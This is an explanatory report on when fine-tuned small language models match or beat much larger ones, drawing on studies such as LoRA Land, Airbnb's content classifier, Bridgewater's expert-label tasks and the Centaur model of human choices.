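# Can Fine-Tuned Small Language Models Match Much Larger Ones?

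## What fine-tuning a small model does and how it is compared with a larger one

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a chosen set of examples after its general training is finished. People fine-tune small language models because they are cheap to run and because, with extra training in one field (medical questions, say, or one company's emails), they sometimes score as well on a test from that field as a general model many times their size. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much the score drops when the inputs change.

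### Parameters, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model makes its predictions using a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. It converts the input text into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A model's size is its number of parameters, and the largest models have more than a trillion. "Small" has no agreed boundary. NVIDIA researchers, in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), counted most models below 10 billion parameters as small because they fit on a consumer device and respond fast enough for one user. A looser limit of about 14 billion includes all the small models discussed below.

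Pretraining sets the values of the model's parameters. Developers run up to tens of trillions of tokens of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text. It has learned grammar, many facts and a fair amount of practical knowledge, but it has not been trained for any particular task.

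Fine-tuning nudges the model in the same way, but with far less data. In instruction tuning, a common form, each example pairs an instruction with a good response. For example, the instruction might ask which department should handle an email, with the email included, and the response might be "Claims". When a larger model writes the responses, the process is usually called distillation. The NVIDIA researchers give 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for a small model. Training usually goes through the whole set several times, and each pass is called an epoch. The model before fine-tuning is called the starting model.

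Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, the adapter. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant and A and B are two thin grids whose shared narrow side is the rank. A square grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an AI company, compared the two methods at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction sets, and fell behind when the data held more information than the adapter had room for.

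Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers instead of written examples. A program scores each answer (for a mathematics problem, right or wrong), and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Each score provides little information. Thinking Machines estimated one bit per attempt, so 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide 320,000 bits, while a single written solution of a thousand tokens provides on the order of a thousand bits. Such rewards can strengthen an approach the starting model already uses some of the time, but they are a poor way to teach it facts it doesn't know.

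### Why small models cost less and hold fewer facts

In an ordinary model every parameter takes part in producing every token, so larger models need more computation per answer. The NVIDIA researchers estimated that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed to serve a model with 70 to 175 billion. They acknowledged that the provider of one big general model can keep its machines busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company's own specialized model may sit idle half the day and still need staff to look after it. They considered it unsettled whether this cancels the saving.

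A model must store in its parameters any fact it can't work out from general principles, such as the year an obscure bridge opened. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2024) trained models on controlled sets of made-up facts and found that they could store at most about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu estimated to be more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

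Reaching that ceiling takes a lot of repetition. Models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times, according to the summary of this work in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). Most obscure facts appear on the web far less often than that, and they have to share the model's limited capacity with everything else in the training text.

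*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 openly available models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Every tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy, so an 8-billion-parameter model would trail an 800-billion-parameter one by roughly 32 points. Some of that increase comes from the design, because Li removed questions that a larger reference model got wrong and a smaller one got right. Li also compared models by release date. On general benchmarks, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so newer models need fewer parameters to reach a given score. If factual recall had improved at the same rate, models of a fixed size would have gained about 1.3 points a month on Li's questions. They gained 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero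 and harder to attribute to the way Li chose the questions.

Li's explanation is that better training methods can pack procedures such as reasoning, parsing and following instructions into fewer parameters, but can't do the same for facts. If that is right, how well a small model can do depends heavily on how much of the task is recalling facts.

### Format, procedure and facts

An improvement after fine-tuning can come from a format, a procedure or a body of facts, and an accuracy score does not distinguish them.

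A format or labelling convention is the easiest thing to teach by fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a model may be able to tell a complaint from a refund request and still fail a test because the answer key uses the codes C2 and R1. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large general model, on a few hundred chats rewritten in one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or formal. A second model matched its replies to the right tone 96.3% of the time. When the same model was fine-tuned instead on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, it answered only 11% of exam questions about those events. A shortage of parameters can hardly be the reason, since the model was large. Part of the problem was that it trained on articles but was tested with questions, and in a much larger run of experiments question-and-answer pairs worked far better than articles.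 Even then, the model often failed to use a fact as one step in a longer piece of reasoning, though it could give that fact when asked directly.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 questions it already answered reliably and 8,000 it never got right, and tested it during training on known facts held out of the training set. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question-and-answer format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall when they left the unknown facts out of the training set.

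The damage grew with the number of new facts about invented places with realistic names, but a million facts attached to random identification codes did almost none, so a lack of space was not the cause. The new entries seem to interfere with old ones that resemble them. An extra training penalty for drifting from earlier answers cut the damage to about 2 points, but a team that fine-tunes in the ordinary way on facts its model lacks should expect damage.

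A procedure is a method that also works on inputs the training set didn't contain, such as a way of turning questions into database queries. Most people hope fine-tuning will teach the model a procedure. Of the three, it is also the easiest to wrongly conclude that a model has learned, because the model can reach the right answer by relying on a surface feature that happens to accompany it in the training examples. If the test examples share that feature, the model scores as well as if it had learned the procedure.

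### Four comparisons

A fine-tuned small model can do better than a large one in some comparisons and worse in others, so a claim that it "beats" the large model depends on which comparison is used.

Comparing a fine-tuned small model with its own starting model measures what the training added, but gives little guidance on which model to use. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, two medically tuned models gained about 17% and 20% over their starting models, yet an 8-billion-parameter model with no medical tuning had the highest average on the same tests.

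The comparison a buyer cares about is between the fine-tuned small model and a larger untuned model with a good prompt. This comparison is only as fair as the prompt. If the instructions list the department codes without explaining them, the large model has to guess at a house convention that the small one learned from 10,000 examples. Comparing the small model with the larger one tuned on the same data isolates the effect of size, but researchers often skip this comparison because large models are expensive to tune and their owners may not allow it.

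Any of these comparisons can be repeated on data that differ from the training set in source, task or difficulty. Such data are called out-of-distribution, while new items of the same kind as the training examples are in-distribution. An improvement from fine-tuning is a narrow gain if it largely disappears on out-of-distribution data, and transfer if it persists.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. An insurer wants to route incoming emails to eight departments. It fine-tunes a small model on 10,000 old emails and tests it on 1,000 others from the same months. In 800 of the test emails, the customer has copied a phrase from one of the insurer's standard forms that makes the right department almost certain. The other 200 require some understanding of the email. Later the insurer buys a rival whose customers use different forms, and only 100 emails in 1,000 contain a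 familiar phrase.

| Model | Emails with a familiar phrase | Other emails | Old customers (800 + 200) | New customers (100 + 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before tuning | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Small, tuned | 98% | 60% | 90.4% | 63.8% |
| Large, good prompt | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Large, tuned | 99% | 92% | 97.6% | 92.7% |

On the old customers' mail, the tuned small model scores 30 points higher than it did before tuning and slightly higher than the large model. On the new customers' mail, it scores 26 points below the large model and less than 4 points above its starting model. Only the mix of emails differs between the two tests. With these numbers, the small model matches the prompted large one as long as at least about 79% of the mail contains a familiar phrase, so an insurer whose mail never changes would be right to use it.

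Suppose that tuning had also raised the small model's accuracy on the harder emails from 60% to 85%. Its score on the old customers' emails, which the insurer used for its test, would be 95.4% instead of 90.4%, a difference that a manager might put down to luck. On the new customers' emails, its score would be 86.3% instead of 63.8%.

### An early case: naming molecules

Fauber (2024), in *Pretrained Generative Language Models as General Learning Frameworks for Sequence-Based Tasks*, fine-tuned very small models to translate chemical notation into chemical names, which no language model of the time could do. The input was a molecule written in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of characters (ethanol is CCO). The output was the molecule's systematic name under the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). Fauber used the OPT family, a set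 of openly available models of different sizes but similar design, and drew the examples from PubChem, a public database of chemicals.

Before tuning, every model Fauber tried, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, named 0% of 1,000 test molecules exactly right. After instruction tuning on 100,000 examples, the OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters got 21% exactly right. Training on a million examples raised that to 71% and took less than an hour. Model size also mattered. Two other models with 1.1 billion parameters reached 68% and 75% after training on the same million examples, while GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached 7%.

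A fine-tuned model of about a billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 71 points to 0, but this is weaker evidence for small models than the gap suggests. Llama 2 received only a generic instruction, with no worked examples. Fauber tuned no model larger than 1.3 billion parameters, and scores were still rising with size, so a tuned 70-billion-parameter model might well have done better. The training and test molecules came from a random split of the same pool, which very likely put close chemical relatives in both sets. Fauber also said that conventional rule-based software remained the best tool for the task.

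In one side experiment, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 21% after full tuning on 100,000 examples but 0% with LoRA adapters. The adapters were small, at rank 8, and sat only on the attention layers, a placement that Thinking Machines later found to be inferior. Still, the result suggests that the task needed a lot of new information in the weights. In another experiment, Fauber reversed the training pairs so that the model learned to turn names into strings, and it could not then turn strings into names.

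General models have since begun to catch up without any chemistry tuning. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, found that models trained to reason at length before answering named 29% to 44% of drug-like molecules correctly, counting any name that a standard program could convert back into the right molecule. Under exact matching in *Chem-R* (2025), a tuned model of 8 billion parameters scored 51%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models Runcie and colleagues tested, scored 1%. The two tests used different molecules, so their scores are not directly comparable. But a molecule can have several valid names, so some of the small model's lead under exact matching must come from having learned the answer key's naming convention. The gap was much smaller in the opposite direction, from name to string, at 47% to 33%.

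### Two views of where this leads

The best-known case for small specialist models is the NVIDIA researchers' position paper on agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to choose tools and carry out a task step by step. The researchers argue that small models are powerful enough for most of these calls, better suited to them, and necessarily cheaper.

Advocates of small models for agents argue that an agent uses little of what a general model can do. Long prompts confine the model to one narrow function, such as filling in the fields of a tool call, and the surrounding code breaks if the output strays from the expected layout. A model tuned to produce one layout should stray less often. Each call also produces an example that the company can train on later. As evidence that small models are capable enough, advocates cite, among others, xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter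 model that scored above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. They would keep large models for open conversation and general reasoning. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly makes small models the default and large ones the fallback for the hardest cases.

The opposing view is that a larger model of the same generation will always do better, however narrow the task, because broad understanding of language and the world helps everywhere. Miessler (2026), in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, compares this to office work, where a person with more general experience is better even at a seemingly small skill like labelling emails. Miessler also expects general models to get cheaper, which would remove the main reason for using a specialised model.

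The NVIDIA researchers answer this objection at length. The studies showing that bigger is better, they say, keep the model's design fixed and leave out fine-tuning. They add that a small model can use more computation on each answer, and that agents break hard problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding helps little. The reply about fine-tuning is the most important and the least well supported. It assumes that a company can easily tune a small model to whatever reliability it needs, but the paper's evidence is mostly benchmark scores from other people's work.

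Recent events have favoured general models over fine-tuned ones, though not uniformly. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that the company told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting has become "cheaper and faster", though OpenAI has a commercial interest in those models. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who says a few firms with their own machine-learning teams, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, are training more than ever while everyone else works on prompts and tools.

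General models also outscored specialised ones on two benchmarks. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experimental evidence, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised ones averaged 25.0%. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which uses clinical cases, the general GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best specialised medical model, although MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both benchmarks compare models that differ in size, age and training, so the results can help people choose a model today but can't show what fine-tuning contributed.

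Physicians reached the opposite verdict in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), rating a specialised clinical tool above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on real questions from practice. The researchers attribute the tool's lead to "substantial engineering and customization" and acknowledge that better prompts might have helped the general models. The result favours specialising, but it isn't evidence for or against small models.

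The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Advocates of small models assume a task that doesn't change, like the insurer's old mail, while the generalists have in mind changing inputs and rival models that improve every few months. Small models improve too, and a company can repeat its tuning on a newer one. According to Li, a newer model of the same size will have better procedures but hardly any more facts.

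## Sorting and labelling text: LoRA Land, Airbnb and Bridgewater

Fine-tuned small models have their longest record of beating larger ones at sorting text into categories, as the insurer's email router does. Each answer is short and comes from a fixed list, and a company that has sorted its mail by hand for years already has thousands of labelled examples.

### LoRA Land and the tasks GPT-4 kept

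The best-known early result came in May 2024 from Predibase, a company that sold tools for fine-tuning and running models. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten open models of roughly 2.5 to 8.5 billion parameters separately on each of 31 tasks, producing 310 tuned models. Most of the tasks involved labelling, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, whether two questions mean the same thing, or which topic a news article belongs to. The rest covered short pieces of writing, code, database queries and school mathematics.

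The team trained every model with the same settings, without adjusting them for individual tasks. Each LoRA adapter had rank 8 and was trained for 40,000 steps, with one example per step. The team compressed the original weights so that training fitted on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. They mainly compared the results with those of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which received a short instruction, the list of possible classes if the task had one, and at most one worked example.

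On a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the 31 tasks, GPT-4 scored 66.1 and the best tuned small model for each task scored 75.6. The best small model before tuning had scored 50.6. Tuned models beat GPT-4 on 24 tasks and tied with it on one, a set of customer-support calls that both labelled perfectly. The often-repeated figure of 25 tasks out of 31 counts the tie as a win. GPT-4 stayed ahead on these six:

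| Task | Best tuned small model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python programs (HumanEval) | 43.3 | 82.9 |
| Exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 58.9 | 77.4 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 87.3 | 93.0 |
| School science questions (ARC) | 91.5 | 94.7 |
| Database queries (WikiSQL) | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 90.9 | 91.1 |

The last row is effectively a tie, since the team tested on at most 1,000 examples per task and the gap amounts to two questions. The two large losses are more informative. MMLU tests wide factual knowledge, which small models have little room to store. Programming was the only one of the 31 tasks whose training and test examples came from different datasets. The models trained on one collection of coding exercises and were tested on another, the HumanEval benchmark. This out-of-distribution test produced LoRA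 Land's worst score relative to GPT-4, but programming is hard for small models anyway, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the change of dataset.

The largest wins came on tasks where GPT-4 did implausibly badly. It labelled the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 correctly only 30.9% of the time, against 84.3% for the best tuned model, yet it got 94.2% on another sentiment task with just two labels. GPT-4 could clearly recognise sentiment, but it probably didn't divide it into categories the way the tweet dataset does. On Reuters news topics it scored 1.4 out of 100, which looks more like a mismatch with the form of the answer key than ignorance of the news. Four tasks (the tweets, the Reuters topics, legal documents and questions about a passage) account for more than half of the tuned models' net advantage. Without them, the average lead falls from 9.5 points to 4.5.

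Zhao and colleagues used plain prompts so that all the models would face the same conditions, and they list this among the study's limitations. The choice hurt GPT-4 most on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning. It solved only 37.3% of grade-school mathematics problems with a prompt that didn't ask for such reasoning. Picking the best of ten tuned models for each task mattered less than one might expect, because the strongest single starting model, Zephyr-7B, averaged 74.2 after tuning. Tuned models with about 7 billion parameters beat those with about 2 billion on 29 of the 31 tasks.

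### The same contest against newer models

Tuned small models have continued to beat newer commercial models than the GPT-4 of 2023 on some labelling tasks. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compared nine models on 2,000 descriptions of terrorist attacks and other violent events. The best commercial model, a version of Gemini Flash, labelled 65.9% correctly from instructions alone. A tuned 8-billion-parameter model reached 72.9%, and ConfliBERT, with only 110 million parameters, did best at 79.7%. ConfliBERT belongs to an older family of models, named after Google's BERT, that label text but don't write it. The political scientists who ran the comparison acknowledge that worked examples or step-by-step reasoning would probably have improved the commercial models' scores.

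A model of the older kind sorted patents about as well as a newer one almost ten times its size. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, tuned both kinds to sort patents for Clarivate, a company that sells patent data. On Clarivate's private collection, a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters scored 86.0 out of 100 and PatentBERT, with 346 million, scored 85.4. On a public collection, PatentBERT scored 80.1 and the Llama model 78.5.

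Tuning seems to help when labels follow specific written guidelines rather than common usage. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that large models given no examples matched or beat a tuned BERT-type model at judging sentiment. The tuned models beat most of the large ones at sorting texts by genre and topic, where the categories follow written guidelines that a general model won't necessarily match. Nearly everyone means the same thing by "negative", but the guideline's writers decide where "opinion" ends and "promotion" begins.

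### Airbnb's classifier

Public benchmarks leave out speed, price and traffic, which can matter as much as accuracy to a company that labels text continuously. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a model that Airbnb runs on live content to catch breaches of its rules on transparent pricing and payment. Airbnb's systems call the model thousands of times a minute and need a score within 200 milliseconds. The check runs before the content appears on the site, so a false alarm blocks legitimate content.

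Airbnb fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of examples from its own platform, with identifying details removed. Its engineers tested the model on 10,000 weighted examples held out of training. They compared it with larger open models, which they ran on their own hardware, and with commercial models, which they called through the makers' services. None of the comparison models had been tuned on Airbnb's data.

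The engineers scored the models by F1, which suits tasks where one class is rare. Two quantities go into it. Precision, P, is the share of flagged items that really break the rules, and recall, R, is the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only when both are high. With a prompt of about 400 words, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of about 0.88. It caught nearly every violation, but 18 of every 100 items it flagged were innocent. Fine-tuning raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902.

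Gibson and Elmalaha also wrote a much longer prompt, about 2,700 words, that described each kind of violation with worked examples and common false alarms. The large commercial models gained one to three points from it and roughly matched the small tuned model on accuracy. The small, fast models that were not tuned gained only a little and stayed far behind.

The tuned model typically answered in 35 milliseconds, and 99% of its answers came within about 85 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically took about 900 milliseconds and sometimes several seconds, so Airbnb could not have used them for this job however accurate they were. The small model also returns a probability, so engineers can set the blocking threshold wherever they want. The large generative models returned only a verdict, so changing their balance between false alarms and missed violations means rewriting the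 prompt. Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data slightly favours models that return a probability, but Gibson and Elmalaha report that plain accuracy ranked the models in nearly the same order.

The "1% of the cost" in their title depends on traffic. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while large commercial models charge for every call. Airbnb found that the two cost about the same at 15 to 30 calls a minute. One GPU can handle thousands of calls a minute. At 3,000, a commercial model costs about a hundred times as much as it does at 30, while the GPU still costs the same. A business with ten calls a minute would save money by using the commercial model.

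Airbnb's test shows that the model works on the content Airbnb sees now, but it doesn't measure how well the model would work if the rules changed or hosts found new ways around them. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a large model with a good prompt for tasks that change from week to week.

### Bridgewater's document tasks

At the hedge fund Bridgewater, large models stayed behind even after experts had written their prompts. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, describe six chores that the fund's investment staff do every day:

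- deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional
- deciding whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading
- deciding whether a research document helps answer an investor's question
- telling routine research reports from those with new analysis, and finding the last page of the new part
- finding where the boilerplate begins in a document
- finding where the boilerplate begins in an email

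The model they tuned, Qwen3-235B, has 235 billion parameters, about 17 times the upper limit for a small model in this report, so the case isn't direct evidence about small models. It is included because it isolates the value of the labels.

Accuracy meant agreement with Bridgewater's own investors, averaged over the six tasks. The team tested each commercial model first with a prompt that only stated the task and then with instructions from their experts.

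| Model | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

The tuned Qwen model reached 84.7% accuracy. It made 15.3 mistakes per 100 documents, about 30% fewer than the 21.8 GPT-5.5 made with the expert prompt, and cost roughly a fourteenth as much to run. Its lead was only 6.5 points because the expert prompt had already raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by nearly 30 points. If the team had tested GPT-5.5 only with the plain prompt, the lead would have been 36 points. LoRA Land's prompts were close to the plain kind, which is a good reason to treat its margins as upper limits.

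The result also took unusual effort. Standard reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the investors' labels, greatly improved the model but left it short of 80%, the level at which Bridgewater's investors would trust it. At that stage it led GPT-5.5 by less than two points, if at all. The team got past 80% by changing the training method. Giving each batch of examples to a single task, in rotation, improved results by 12.1% compared with mixing the tasks together, and a different way of computing the updates improved them by 10.1%. On-policy distillation, in which the model also learns from a stronger teacher, helped too. A company that ordered an ordinary fine-tuning job might have ended up with a model no more accurate than a well-prompted GPT-5.5, though still cheaper.

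Both companies behind the study have a commercial interest in its result. Thinking Machines, which published the article with Bridgewater, sells Tinker, the service on which the team trained the model, and Bridgewater sells its investment judgment. The Decoder's news report, *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*, points out that the numbers come from an internal evaluation and that the comparison isn't truly independent. The improvement from better prompts is perhaps the study's most believable figure, because it runs against the sellers' interest.

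### Why a prompt could not carry the experts' labels

According to Su and colleagues, the gap remains because a prompt can contain only what the expert manages to put into words, and experts often can't say how they decide. They give the example of two *Financial Times* headlines. In the first, Donald Trump insists that Greenland belongs to him. In the second, US stocks fall sharply after Trump threatens new tariffs on China. Both stories involve geopolitics and finance, but the investors marked only the second as relevant to US markets, because in context nobody would take the first seriously.

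A model told to "flag political news that could move markets" would flag both stories. A narrower instruction could exclude the Greenland story but wouldn't help with the next odd headline. The investors judge how likely a threat is to come true and how much money would move if it did. They do this too quickly to notice the steps. Fine-tuning needs only their decisions, because a model trained on many labelled documents learns what separates the relevant ones from the rest, even if no one can describe the difference.

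When the experts could state a distinction, putting it in the prompt worked well. For example, they realised that a small company's stock-market launch is financial news but does not interest an investor who follows whole economies. They asked the models to sort articles into three groups instead of two (relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant), and accuracy on that task rose. Software that searches automatically for better prompts found no further improvements.

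One explanation for how a small model can beat a larger one in results like these is that some labels record a judgment or convention that exists only inside one organisation. A general model can't have learned it from public text, however many parameters it has, but a small model can learn it from the labels. In Bridgewater's own version of the article, the team credits "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text". The Decoder adds that the firms with the most valuable data have the strongest reason to keep it from the big AI companies, which might turn it into a competing product.

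The argument explains why a tuned model does better than an untuned one, but it gives no reason to expect a small model to beat a large one with the same tuning. Bridgewater, free to choose, picked a model with 235 billion parameters, and in LoRA Land the larger tuned model nearly always won. Small models benefit because a company can more easily afford to tune them, and because the owners of the largest models may not allow tuning.

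The advantage also shrinks when the labelling convention can be written down. Airbnb's rules were explicit enough that 2,700 words brought the large models level, so training on private examples gave Airbnb a faster and cheaper model but not better results. Bridgewater's investors had no comparable set of written rules.

Private labels have to be right, too. Bridgewater first bought labels from outside contractors without financial expertise, and models trained on them did poorly because many were wrong. Asking investors to recheck everything would have cost too much. Instead, the team trained a model on the flawed labels and ran it over the same documents. Where its answer still differed from the label, either the case was hard or the label was wrong, and the team sent only those cases to the investors. Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*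 describes a related method for teaching a model to spot clickbait advertisements. A general model makes a first pass over the advertisements, and engineers then look for the most informative examples. As a result, some of Google's larger production models needed up to 10,000 times less training data, with no loss of quality.

### How many labels it takes

The number of labels a small model needs to overtake a general one varies widely by task. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured this number against Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Jev needs no examples of the task, and it was the most accurate untuned model that answered within 100 milliseconds in Airbnb's test.

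DeBERTa, a classifier related to BERT, overtook Jev on a hate-speech dataset after training on 100 to 250 labelled examples. It needed 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, a set of user requests with 64 possible intents. It never clearly overtook Jev on CLINC150, which has 150 intents, even with the full training set. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 with a LoRA adapter needed fewer examples. It passed Jev with at most 100 on two of the five datasets and with at most 2,500 on all five, though only barely on CLINC150.

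One likely reason for the spread is that most intent names are self-explanatory. A general model can match messages to "cancel order" without further training, but what counts as hate speech depends on the people who wrote the guidelines. This pattern would follow from the private-labels argument. However, Iqbal and colleagues made the intent tasks easier than real routing by offering only 3 to 22 options at a time and always including the right one.

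Iqbal and colleagues also tested how well the models' confidence scores held up when the mix of messages changed. For example, a bank might send a message to a human whenever the model is less than 90% confident. If an outage raised complaints from one message in ten to four in ten, the model's confidence scores might become less reliable. They simulated such changes by redrawing the test messages in new proportions. Over 2,000 simulated shifts, the average loss of reliability differed by at most one point between Jev's confidence scores and DeBERTa's, so the tuned classifier held up about as well as the general model. The messages within each class stayed the same, though. The insurer's new customers, who word their messages differently, would be a harder test.

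### What the tuning changes

Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, studied what a small model gains and loses when it learns to choose from a list, using two open Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They took the option whose number the model gave the highest probability, rather than having the model write an answer, so it could never return an invalid choice.

One of their tests was Banking77, a set of 3,080 customer messages to a bank, each labelled with one of 77 intents. The training data did not include Banking77, but it did include three other intent datasets, covering voice assistants, online shops and assorted everyday requests. These datasets made up 3,000 of the 12,000 examples in the mixture behind the figures below. The rest were reasoning exercises and questions about long documents. MMLU and TriviaQA, a quiz that models must answer from memory, measured whether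 anything else had improved.

| Model | Banking77 | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, original | 22.2% | 46.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, tuned | 60.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 69.0% | 77.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, tuned | 75.2% | 77.3% | 42.3% |

Fine-tuning nearly tripled the smaller model's score on a dataset it had never trained on, so what it learned transferred, though only to the same kind of task. The scoring method already ruled out invalid answers, so the gain can't have come from obeying the answer format. The model must have become better at matching a message to one entry in a long list. Even so, it scored below the untuned 4-billion-parameter model, which is six times its size, and far below GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 86.0%.

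Scores on MMLU and TriviaQA hardly changed at either size. Li and Wagle conclude that this kind of tuning makes a model better at choosing among options but can't add knowledge that the starting model lacks. But their training data contained little of that knowledge, so the flat scores show only that a model doesn't pick up new facts by learning to sort.

In another experiment, Li and Wagle trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a different mixture of 95,461 examples, about half of them intents and the rest everyday commonsense questions. Its Banking77 score rose further, to 76.7%, but its accuracy on JevBench, a mixed set of 231 decisions, fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. The model answered "yes" to 49 of the 74 yes/no questions, up from 36 before tuning, when "yes" was correct for 35. The training set had no yes/no questions. It also had only 250 examples where "none of these" was correct, and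 the average probability the model gave to such options on the test dropped from 5.6% to 1.0%. An insurer using the model to route emails would notice that quickly, because "none of these" is the right answer for an email about something new.

The usual check during training would not have revealed the problem, because the model's error measure on held-out examples from one of the intent collections fell from 0.65 to 0.001 while its JevBench score got worse in the same run. Li and Wagle reversed most of the decline by cutting each intent collection to 1,000 examples and adding reasoning tasks in which "no", "unknown" and "none of the above" were often right. The 4-billion-parameter model then returned to 81.4% on JevBench and kept a gain of 6.9 points on Banking77. However, they had chosen the new tasks after studying the model's mistakes on JevBench, so its recovery on that test is partly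 due to their knowledge of what the test contains.

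## Predicting human choices: fourteen small models against a 70-billion-parameter one

The labelling studies mostly compared tuned small models with untuned large ones. Psychology researchers have run a cleaner test of the effect of size. They tuned a 70-billion-parameter model and fourteen models of at most 14 billion parameters on the same ten million human decisions, then tested them on experiments from the training data and on new ones.

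### Centaur and its score

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict what a person will do in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They gathered publicly available data from 160 experiments and rewrote each participant's session as plain text, with the instructions followed by what the person saw, chose and was told on each trial. In a typical experiment, the participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The collection, called Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people.

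The team started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter, which increased the parameter count by only 0.15%. The training loss counted only the words that recorded a human choice, so the model learned to predict people's choices rather than the text of the instructions. They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%.

To score a model, the researchers give it a session up to the moment of a choice and record the probability it assigns to the option the person actually took. If that probability is p, the penalty is −ln p. The average penalty over n choices is the negative log-likelihood:

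NLL = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A lower NLL is better. A model that gave the person's choice a probability of 90% gets a penalty of 0.11, one that gave it 50% gets 0.69, and one that gave it 10% gets 2.30, so the penalty is large for confident mistakes. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69, and among four it scores 1.39. For an average NLL, e^−NLL gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to people's choices.

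No model can reach zero, because people aren't fully predictable. If someone picks the left machine 70% of the time and the right one 30%, with no pattern, even a perfect model of that person scores 0.61.

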